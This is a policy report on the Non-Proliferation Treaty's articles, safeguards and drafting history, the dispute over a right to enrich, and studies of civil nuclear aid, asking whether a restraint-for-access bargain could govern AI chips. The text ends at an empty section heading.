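# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of restraint for access, and whether it can work for AI compute

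## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and what AI compute is

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and nearly every state has since joined. The five parties that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 promise to negotiate about disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its nuclear industry. Many of these other parties see their right to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes as what they get in return.

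Some writers on AI policy have proposed a similar exchange for advanced AI chips, in which a state gets access to the chips if it accepts limits on how it uses them. How well this would work depends on details of the treaty that a short summary leaves out, and on some facts about chips.

### The treaty's main articles

The NPT divides states into two classes with different duties. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, China because of a test in 1964. A state that first tested after that date can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five could veto under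 Article VIII.

Articles I and II ban the spread of the weapons themselves. Article I prohibits nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article II prohibits non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving nuclear weapons, making them, or seeking help to make them.

Neither article mentions the material that goes into a bomb, though obtaining it is the hard part of building one. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors, or to about 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can extract it. These materials and processes all have civilian uses, so a state can comply with the treaty and still be "a screw's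 turn" from a weapon, as Carl Robichaud, who runs grant-making on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, put it in a 2023 essay for Asterisk magazine.

Article III obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning accounting, monitoring and inspection, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever it is. It also forbids every party to send nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce bomb-usable material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. This export condition is the part of the treaty closest to the AI proposals, because it makes supply conditional on inspection.

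Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II. It also commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The text sets no quantity, price or timetable for that exchange. Governments still dispute whether the right is unconditional and how much suppliers must share.

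Article VI commits every party, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice read it more strictly in a 1996 advisory opinion, finding a duty to bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as to pursue them. American and Russian stockpiles fell from a peak of over 60,000 weapons in the mid-1980s to roughly 8,000 in 2020, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's online course *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The weapon states cite this reduction as compliance, while many other parties object that thousands of weapons remain.

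Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement. North Korea is the only state to have used this provision. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the decision that June, declared it final in January 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006, according to Sokolski's *International Nuclear Controls* (2025). Iran may follow. Members of its parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

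### The IAEA and its safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna that is older than the treaty, does the checking. Its basic method resembles a financial audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare a plant's operating records with the state's reports, measure the stock, take environmental samples, and install tamper-proof seals and cameras. The IAEA describes its routine inspections as limited to "strategic points", the places through which material should flow. If a state's information is inconsistent, the agency can ask for a special inspection.

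An audit of declared material can miss what a state does not declare. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. They can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take samples at places the state never declared.

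The Additional Protocol binds only states that accept it. In 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, 137 of which also had an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

The weapon states do not have to accept safeguards, but all five have made voluntary agreements covering civilian material and sites, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, have put particular civilian facilities under safeguards. The agency cannot punish a state that cheats. It can report the violation, but the response then depends on what other governments are willing to do, which in past cases has ranged from sanctions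 to air strikes.

### What people mean by the "grand bargain"

Diplomats and scholars often call the NPT a "grand bargain" resting on the "three pillars" of non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. Neither "bargain" nor "pillar" appears in the treaty. Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in the United States, traces the pillars to a speech by Italy's representative at the first review conference, in 1975. The three pillars in that speech were different, a set of "balances" between the parties' duties, security and technological prospects.

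Writers disagree about what the bargain exchanges. Nonproliferation eLearning defines it as restraint by most states in return for disarmament by the few that have nuclear weapons, and does not mention reactors. The British think tank BASIC used the phrase in 2026 for all three pillars together. The choice of definition has legal consequences. In a book reviewed by the Arms Control Association, the scholar Daniel Joyner treats the treaty as a "quid pro quo grand bargain" and accuses the nuclear-weapon states of unlawfully giving the other states less than they were due.

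Sokolski argues that the treaty has one pillar with two struts rather than equal pillars, and that Articles I to III govern how to read the rest. His argument is partly historical. The lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) trace Articles I to III to a proposal that Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first made at the United Nations in 1958. Aiken feared that each new nuclear power would make accidental war more likely, or let a small state drag larger ones into a war. On this view, a state that gave up the bomb needed nothing further in return, because its neighbours gave it up too. The provisions on sharing technology and on disarmament came later, from negotiators who worried instead about the arms race between the superpowers.

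This disagreement matters for compute because the AI proposals borrow one part of the NPT, the exchange of restraint for access. If Aiken was right about what states gain from non-proliferation, access may never have been what kept states in the treaty, and an agreement that offered only chips would lack the benefit that did.

The treaty is currently in trouble. The UN counts 191 parties to it, and in 2026 their review conference, held every five years, ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded the parties afterwards that their legal obligations remain in force.

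### Chips, training and inference

Compute means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the specialised chips that supply it. Most of these chips descend from graphics processors. They do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at the precision common in training. People describe a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP.

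An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running the model on batches of examples and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce errors. Inference means using the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. By a common rule of thumb, training on text takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes two.

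Take a model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about 26 days for that training run. A thousand-token answer from the finished model takes about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which a single chip at full speed can do in two seconds. Training happens once and takes far more computation than inference, which takes a small amount each time someone uses the model. The same chips can do both. The trained model is a file of perhaps two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

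Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia, in California, is the leading designer. AMD, Google and Amazon design competing chips, and Huawei is the best-known designer in China. The American firms send most of their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and TSMC's most advanced production lines depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean firms and one American one.

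### Why some writers compare chips with uranium

That short list of suppliers is the main reason for the comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case. An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are intangible and easy to copy, but chips are physical objects made by a concentrated industry, which makes them easier for governments to control. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk reaches the same conclusion by starting from nuclear non-proliferation, which works by monitoring the plants that produce highly enriched uranium and plutonium. For AI, the most likely equivalent choke point is the large server cluster, which outsiders can locate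 and observe.

Sastry and colleagues also list limits of the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. There is no nuclear equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights, which lets a state that could never have trained the model run it.

Another difference may matter more than either of these. Enrichment changes uranium in a way that an inspector with the right instrument can measure, but a chip that has spent a month training a dangerous model is physically the same as one that has spent it translating documents. Hickey (2024), one of the works in the review by Hatz, draws on the history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 US–Soviet missile ban, for the concept of distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the permitted use of a technology from the forbidden one. Hickey argues that AI agreements will be hard to verify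 until distinguishability improves. Baker (2023) is more hopeful and thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on hardware.

Robichaud raises a more awkward objection, that experts do not broadly agree on which AI activities are dangerous. The IAEA can do its job because they do broadly agree about nuclear activities. Many of the people most worried about AI fear a powerful civilian system as much as a military one. If they are right, a line between peaceful and military use would be in the wrong place, however well inspectors could police it. One alternative is a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run must be reported, needs a permit, or is illegal.

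Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where it fails, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear method will not work for AI. That seems right, provided one identifies which part of the analogy fails.

### Five questions for each case

The following test was devised for this report and does not come from the treaty or the literature. It is meant to be applied to each of the nuclear and AI cases in turn.

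1. Can an outsider tell permitted use from forbidden use? For uranium the enrichment level gives a number to measure, although the same plant can produce reactor fuel and bomb material. For chips it is not yet clear what the number would be.

2. Can suppliers withhold what they offer? Access works as an inducement only while the other side cannot make the thing itself or buy it from a rival.

3. Can anyone check compliance? This is separate from distinguishability. An inspector standing in Iraq's covert facilities would have known what they were for. The trouble was that no inspector knew to go there.

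4. Have the parties settled who keeps the dangerous capability? The NPT did it with a date. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whom Hatz also reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread. They doubt that the leading AI powers have reached that point.

5. Do the restrained parties gain enough to stay? The gains can include technology, an ally's protection, or the knowledge that a neighbour has accepted the same limits. They have to outweigh whatever a state could do by leaving, and a state that left a chip agreement would still have the chips already delivered.

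## The negotiation of Articles IV and V, 1965–1968

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT together, then spent about nine months adjusting it to what other governments wanted. Much of what Article IV promises about technology dates from those months. States that were about to renounce nuclear weapons asked for these promises because they wanted to be sure they weren't also giving up nuclear power.

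### Who wrote the treaty, and what the others asked for

The talks took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980) gives a detailed account by a member of Egypt's delegation. Each superpower submitted its own draft in 1965. The main obstacle was a plan for NATO allies to share a nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to the weapons. After a compromise, the two introduced identical drafts on 24 August 1967, revised them on 18 January 1968 and submitted a joint text on 11 March. The UN General Assembly secured the last changes that spring, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

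The other governments could hold the drafters to five principles that the General Assembly had laid down for the treaty in 1965, one of which called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. According to the New Left Review article *Aims, Limitations and Achievements*, Poland's representative, Andrzej Konopacki, asked bluntly what the non-nuclear countries would receive for renouncing the weapons. He first answered, as Frank Aiken would have, that every state would be safer if the weapons did not spread. But he added that the treaty should not consist of unilateral obligations.

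India went furthest, demanding that the nuclear powers stop making weapons too, and at one stage it proposed that this be the treaty's first article. Its delegate argued that the existing arms race was causing weapons to spread to new countries, so a treaty against the spread alone would not address the cause. Brazil and Sweden made similar criticisms. The superpowers replied that non-proliferation could not wait for disarmament, and the critics got Article VI, which obliges the parties to negotiate on disarmament. States that wanted protection against nuclear attack got a Security Council resolution outside the treaty.

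Peaceful nuclear technology was easier to concede, and the industrial countries pressed for it as hard as the poor ones did. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told parliament in April 1967 that Germany would not accept anything that hindered peaceful nuclear energy, and that its future as a modern industrial state depended on this.

The wording on technology grew with each draft:

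| Draft | Exchange of technology | Help with development |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 1967 | A right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange of information" | A right to contribute, alone or with other states |
| 18 January 1968 | The same right, for "scientific and technological information" | A duty to co-operate, for parties "in a position to do so" |
| 31 May 1968 (final) | The right, plus an undertaking to facilitate the exchange, which now includes equipment and materials | The same duty, with consideration for the needs of developing areas |

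Shaker traces the January changes to Mexico. Nigeria obtained the undertaking to facilitate exchange, Italy the words "equipment" and "materials", and Chile the mention of developing areas. Nigeria's delegate argued that a right to take part in an exchange is worth little unless someone on the other side is obliged to take part too. The United States at first saw no need for the change. When it gave way, its representative told the General Assembly that the text now contained "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" as well as a right for the others.

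### Article IV phrase by phrase

Article IV begins by saying that nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) interprets the clause as recognising a right states already had, as part of their sovereign right to use their natural resources, rather than granting a new one. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, but Romania's delegate took much the same view in 1968, calling the right inherent in a state's sovereign right to develop its economy. The word "inalienable" is weaker than it sounds, because a state can keep the right and still agree not to use all of it, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009 when it promised the United States not to make nuclear fuel.

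Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality" to the phrase "without discrimination". Canada's delegate answered that the phrase already meant that, and Romania dropped the request. Nobody had much reason to argue about the wording in 1968. It has since become awkward because the United States and other suppliers have accepted enrichment or reprocessing in some non-nuclear-weapon states, including Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil, while opposing it in others.

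Shaker takes "in conformity with Articles I and II" to mean only that states must respect the bans on transferring and acquiring nuclear explosives. The final statement of the 2000 review conference added Article III, on safeguards. Goodman accepts that addition, so on his reading Article IV does not protect a secret programme, even if its owner calls it peaceful. Some opponents of enrichment read much more into the phrase, as discussed below.

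Suppliers have always stressed the word "possible" in Article IV's phrase "fullest possible exchange". Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that parties would have to co-operate only as far as they were in a position to, and that "reciprocity may well be a factor". Christopher Ford made the same argument for the United States at the 2005 review conference, and again in a chapter of Sokolski's edited volume *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010). Cuba told the 2005 conference that export controls that hamper peaceful use in practice are "a violation of the Treaty". Iran went further in 2009, claiming compensation for the harm such controls had done to its programme.

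Article IV therefore contains a freedom and a duty. Each party is free to pursue peaceful nuclear energy, whether or not anyone supplies it. All parties must facilitate exchange, and those able to do so must also help others develop peaceful applications. This duty is legally binding, but its wording is so loose that a breach is very hard to prove. A supplier would have to justify refusing all nuclear trade with a party in good standing, but not refusing to sell it an enrichment plant.

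### The guarantees that did not get in

Several governments saw this weakness at the time and tried to repair it.

Italy wanted a guaranteed supply of fuel. It had little coal or oil, and three of its four nuclear power stations would use American designs that burn enriched uranium. Shaker cites 1971 estimates that the three American enrichment plants could do about 17 million units of separative work a year (the standard measure of enrichment effort), compared with 400,000 at the British plant and at most 300,000 at the French one. The Soviet Union could also enrich uranium, but a NATO member could hardly have been comfortable depending on it. In August 1967 Amintore Fanfani, Italy's foreign minister, proposed that the nuclear powers regularly hand over agreed amounts of fissile material for civilian use, with a UN fund to support peaceful projects. Delegates praised the plan but never seriously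 examined it.

In February 1968 Italy tried again with a shorter amendment on the supply of nuclear materials and equipment. Many non-nuclear states supported it. The drafters added the words "materials" and "equipment" to Article IV but left out the guarantee of supply. As consolation, the General Assembly stated in its resolution commending the treaty that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials and equipment. This is close to what Italy had asked for, but the resolution doesn't bind suppliers as the treaty does.

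Other states asked for the technology itself. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, report that some countries demanded recognition of a right to the "entire fuel cycle", including enrichment and reprocessing, but did not get it. An opinion article in The Wall Street Journal attributes the amendment to Mexico. If so, Mexico secured a duty to co-operate without the part that would have specified what co-operation had to include.

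West Germany and Switzerland also wanted a binding promise to share the by-products of weapons research. Enrichment had come out of the atomic bomb project, and they worried that countries without weapons programmes would fall behind in industry. The promise stayed in the preamble, where it is not binding. This may not have mattered much. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, called the industrial spin-off "infinitesimal", and Sweden's delegate said that reactor research no longer suffered from the lack of a weapons programme.

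Goodman concludes from this history that the lack of detail in Article IV was deliberate. The United States also made clear that the undertaking to facilitate exchange would not override existing laws and policies, including export controls and intellectual property rights, or compel anyone to supply. The recipients therefore signed knowing roughly what they had failed to obtain, and some kept asking for it. At a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states that September, Spain's delegate complained that secrecy about uranium processing was contrary to the spirit of Article IV, and a Swiss draft called for access to enrichment technology. Switzerland eventually supported a resolution that only invited the nuclear powers to keep the IAEA informed about what they might declassify.

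Two years later the United States did show some willingness to share its enrichment method with allies. Shaker credits this more to the competing centrifuge project that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had started than to anything said at the conference.

### What the drafters said about enrichment

The negotiators never defined the word "manufacture" in Article II. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate, described manufacture as a long ladder and asked on which rung the ban should fall. A ban that began at final assembly would come too late, while one that began at laboratory research would be intrusive and impossible to police. Myrdal wanted it to begin somewhere in between, and enrichment was an obvious candidate.

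The treaty doesn't specify which activities count as manufacturing a weapon. The Soviet draft of 1965 would have banned preparing to manufacture weapons as well as manufacturing them, but the final text left that wording out. In a memorandum of November 1967, Switzerland said that it read Article II as not covering enrichment, plutonium extraction or fuel fabrication for civil purposes, and suggested that the two drafters could confirm this.

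William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the American answer in Senate hearings in 1968. He said that manufacture could not be completely defined, but that purpose would count. Building a prototype explosive would be manufacture, and so would making components that had no use except in an explosive. Neither enriching uranium "in connection with a peaceful program" nor stockpiling the product would violate Article II, so long as both were under safeguards. In a less often quoted qualification, Foster added that safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not in themselves settle whether an activity complied.

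According to Goodman, American negotiators had told other governments the same thing about enrichment during the talks. Goodman treats these statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the text together and jointly decided how to answer proposed amendments. That may be a little strong, since an explanation to one country's legislature doesn't bind the other parties. Still, the explanation is good evidence of how one of the two countries that drafted the treaty understood it. The Senate had that explanation when it consented to ratification in March 1969, by 83 votes to 15 according to *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

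### Is there a right to enrich?

Iran makes the broadest version of the claim. At the 2026 review conference its ambassador, Najafi (2026), asked the parties to reaffirm "an inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle". In December Iran's mission in Vienna said that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument limits enrichment to 3 percent, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. This is correct for the NPT, which sets no numerical limit on enrichment. Russia's envoy has also defended Iran's "inalienable right" to a nuclear programme, according to Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026).

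Governments on good terms with Washington have also defended this right. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that states without fuel-making plants forgo them in exchange for an assured supply of fuel. Sokolski's 2010 volume lists Australia, Canada, South Africa and Argentina among those unwilling to give up the right.

Sokolski and Squassoni deny that the right exists. They point out that the treaty's text doesn't mention it and that the attempt to write it in failed. During the talks, British and Swedish diplomats objected that making nuclear fuel was the very activity the treaty was supposed to prevent. They were told the matter would come up later, but it never did. In *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong*, a commentary from June 2026, Sokolski adds Burma to the objectors. He says they reasoned that a state that enriches uranium is so close to a bomb that inspectors could not detect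 a diversion in time to stop it. The leading American experts had said the same in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which recommended that no national government be allowed to make nuclear fuel.

The drafting history supports about half of this. The conference refused to guarantee fuel-making technology, but those who wanted to ban fuel-making also failed to get a prohibition into the text. The evidence better fits Goodman's position that the treaty doesn't mention enrichment, establishes no right to any specific technology, and generally permits enrichment that doesn't serve to make weapons.

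American officials have struggled to keep to one position, as examples in Ford's chapter show. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, said in 2004 that the treaty gives "no right to such sensitive fuel cycle technologies". A 2005 US paper said that the treaty neither guaranteed nor prohibited any particular facility. In 2007 the Department of Energy wrote that all signatories "retain the right to pursue enrichment and reprocessing" for peaceful purposes. When members of Congress asked whether this was government policy, the State Department replied four months later without answering the question. Sokolski reports that Christopher Yeaw, the US representative at the 2026 conference, called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary". Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, promised a path to civil nuclear power for "responsible NPT States", though the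 word "responsible" does not appear in Article IV.

Ford calls a more ambitious argument against enrichment "safeguardability" and traces it to the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter in the 1970s. In this argument, Article IV protects peaceful activities only if they conform to the treaty's bans on making weapons and helping others make them, and Article III requires safeguards so that other states can tell whether they do. A safeguard is useful only if it gives warning early enough for someone to act. If no inspection of an enrichment plant can give that much warning, enrichment cannot count as peaceful in the treaty's sense, whatever the owner intends. On this view, states have a right to the benefit of nuclear energy, such as electricity, rather than to every machine that helps produce it. Ford has also argued, on the website New Paradigms Forum, that "research, production and use"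 refers to nuclear energy itself and not to particular technologies.

*‘Making nuclear fuel’ under the NPT* (2025), a reply to Sokolski and Squassoni on the blog Soldier of the Pen, challenges the factual premise. It points out that the IAEA's stated aim is to detect diversion in time and deter it, which is a lower bar than preventing it. Inspections range from continuous to annual, depending on the material, and the post argues that this leaves time to act before a state could make even a crude device. Sokolski and Squassoni think a state with a fuel-making plant could build bombs within weeks or months. Both sides could be right about detection and still disagree about whether other governments would act effectively on a few weeks' notice.

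The legal step is weaker, as Ford concedes. A committee that drafts a vague text is more plausibly avoiding a question than hiding a prohibition. Article I's ban on assistance applies only to the nuclear-weapon states. The argument would also cast doubt on the legality of Japan's plutonium plants, and few governments that want to stop Iran want that. In Ford's milder version, there is no right either way, so each transfer is a question of policy. That version is defensible, but it cannot establish that a state enriching under inspection has broken the treaty.

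Much of the quarrel comes from using "right" to mean several different things. A party may enrich uranium under safeguards for a peaceful purpose without violating the NPT, but it cannot require anyone else to supply the equipment. Nor does the NPT limit the Security Council's powers under the UN Charter, which the Council has used to impose sanctions on Iran. The permission to enrich also depends on the state's conduct. Iran hid nuclear work that it should have declared, and so lost the presumption that its activities were peaceful.

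As a remedy, Sokolski proposes that suppliers help no additional non-nuclear-weapon state to enrich or reprocess. Suppliers are free to adopt that rule, but it would leave Japan and Germany with plants that Saudi Arabia could not buy. This would create a second privileged class within the treaty, alongside the nuclear-weapon states.

Goodman thinks that arguing about these rights at review conferences is "both bitter and pointless", because the only language everyone will accept is a quotation from the treaty. The 2026 conference gave that view some support. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes a deadlock in which the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, while Iran objected to that sentence and to the removal of a passage condemning attacks on its facilities.

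### Article V and peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s many engineers and governments expected nuclear explosives to be useful for digging canals, excavating and mining. These explosives gave the drafters a harder problem than enrichment did, because peaceful devices were almost indistinguishable from weapons. An enrichment plant can produce fuel for years, and inspectors can measure its output. A device built to dig a harbour could also be used as a weapon, and inspectors could not tell from the device which use its owner intended.

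So the drafters had Articles I and II ban the transfer and acquisition of "other nuclear explosive devices" along with weapons, whatever their intended use. Brazil twice proposed an amendment to Article IV that would have let every party develop explosives for civil use, and failed both times. Unlike explosives, a fuel plant is permitted or forbidden according to its purpose, and in Foster's explanation of enrichment, safeguards gave evidence of that purpose.

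Article V compensated non-nuclear-weapon states for giving up nuclear explosives by promising them the "potential benefits" of peaceful nuclear explosions, without discrimination and under international observation. They would be charged as little as possible for the devices, and nothing for research and development. A state could obtain the service through an international body or by direct agreement with a nuclear power. The nuclear power would carry out the explosion, so the state would receive the finished project, such as a canal, without ever having custody of the device. An AI company makes a similar offer when it sells a model's outputs but keeps the model and the chips.

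By Sokolski's account in the 2010 volume, no state ever applied for a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V, and no nuclear power ever offered one. Cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost so much that conventional explosives were cheaper for every proposed project. Other governments also suspected India, which described its 1974 test as peaceful, and the Soviet Union of using civil engineering as a cover for weapons work. Governments gradually came to regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of the norm against testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, makes no exception for peaceful explosions.

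Sokolski sees a precedent in this. Experience left Article V without practical effect, with no amendment needed, and he argues that experience with covert programmes and missing plutonium could narrow Article IV in the same way, so that states stop treating fuel-making as a protected activity. But the restrained states have more to lose under Article IV. Article V offered them a service that turned out to be worthless and relied on a device they were already forbidden to have, so they lost nothing when it lapsed. Most of the world's power reactors, however, run on enriched uranium. Several non-nuclear-weapon states make their own, and others remember Italy's worry in 1967 about having to buy it from a single country.

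## Civil nuclear aid since the 1950s and whether access bought restraint

Civil nuclear aid is about fifteen years older than the NPT. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in power stations, medicine and farming. The proposal and the American aid that followed it became known as Atoms for Peace. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but it never held the large store of uranium that Eisenhower had described. Most aid passed directly between governments.

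States were therefore already receiving nuclear technology when the treaty promised it to them. Political scientists have used the record of seventy years of aid to study whether access made states more or less likely to build weapons.

### Who gave aid, and how much

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000, and concluded that suppliers used aid to strengthen their allies and to win over the enemies of their enemies. The data gave very little support to the rival explanation, that non-proliferation norms guided the suppliers. This fits poorly with the view that suppliers gave aid in exchange for restraint, since one would then expect the aid to go to states that showed restraint.

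American officials hoped that aid would bring influence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1957 National Security Council report that predicted American pre-eminence in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union used its fuel supplies to keep control of its clients' nuclear programmes.

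The IAEA's own assistance is easier to add up. According to Goodman, the agency spent $2.5 million on it in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. Projects range from radiotherapy for cancer patients in poorer countries to sterilising male insects with radiation, which suppresses the screwworm and the flies that carry sleeping sickness. Inflation, population growth and new IAEA members explain much of the increase, but Goodman calculates that spending rose about 50 percent more than these factors would predict. Other causes therefore account for roughly $50 million a year. Goodman attributes some of this to the treaty, because donors paid extra for projects in NPT countries to show that membership brought benefits.

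Even $156 million is little money in the nuclear industry, where a single large power reactor costs billions. The bigger transfers went through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. By Goodman's count, nuclear power spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30 today.

### Did aid help states build weapons?

Civil nuclear aid could plausibly have helped countries move towards a bomb. A nuclear power programme trains engineers, and its reactors produce plutonium. It gives a government a respectable reason to buy enrichment or reprocessing equipment. It also creates a nuclear establishment that may later lobby for a bomb to enlarge its own budget.

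*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) statistically compared states' civil nuclear cooperation agreements with their later weapons activity. States that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb. This held even for help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

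An agreement is a rough measure of help, though. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, among them Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand, signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek agreements. And if suppliers favoured countries that shared their enemies, as Fuhrmann's other article suggests, then recipients often had enemies, and so had reasons to want a bomb regardless of the aid. Statistical controls for rivalries and past conflicts can remove only part of that problem.

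Other researchers have studied whether particular kinds of aid are dangerous. Matthew Kroenig, one of Fuhrmann's four critics in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), had linked the spread of weapons to "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical assistance. According to Miller's summary, they found that states that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. That finding is uncomfortable for the IAEA, which also runs the inspections, but it does not apply to the agency's aid for radiotherapy and sterile-insect projects. It is also open to the same doubt as Fuhrmann's, because a state planning a bomb would especially want fuel-cycle projects.

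Miller reached a different conclusion by asking a narrower question, whether power reactors lead to weapons. For every country in each year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it started to pursue nuclear weapons. A country counted as starting if it made a cabinet-level decision to pursue weapons, moved towards building one, or developed technology that had no other use.

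| Status of the country that year | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% |

The first pair of rows suggests that reactors slightly reduce the risk, while the second suggests that they more than double it. Both pairs are based on very few events. The 0.17 percent figure comes from a single case, Argentina, and the 0.51 percent figure from four. One of the four is Iran, where construction of the first power reactor had already stopped when the weapons programme began.

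Miller then ran nine regressions, combining three measures of a nuclear energy programme with different sets of controls. None of the nine estimated effects differed reliably from zero, and seven were negative. Using the broad measure, which counts reactors under construction, and controlling for wealth and industry, countries with a programme had 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons in a given year. Countries with a basic industrial capacity had about seven times the odds of those without it.

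Miller acknowledges that a real effect would be hard to detect with so few cases. The results are good evidence against a very large effect, but weaker evidence against a modest one. The figures for states that got the bomb are even less reliable. Of 17 weapons programmes since 1954, four of the nine in countries with an energy programme succeeded (44 percent), as did three of the eight in countries without one (38 percent). If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, because a foreign consortium briefly began building it a reactor, the success rates become 50 and 29 percent.

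Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. The agreements Fuhrmann studies cover training, research reactors and much else, while Miller deliberately leaves research reactors out. Know-how and research equipment may well help a weapons programme, while a commercial power station may add little to that help and attract a great deal of outside attention.

### How reactors gave suppliers leverage

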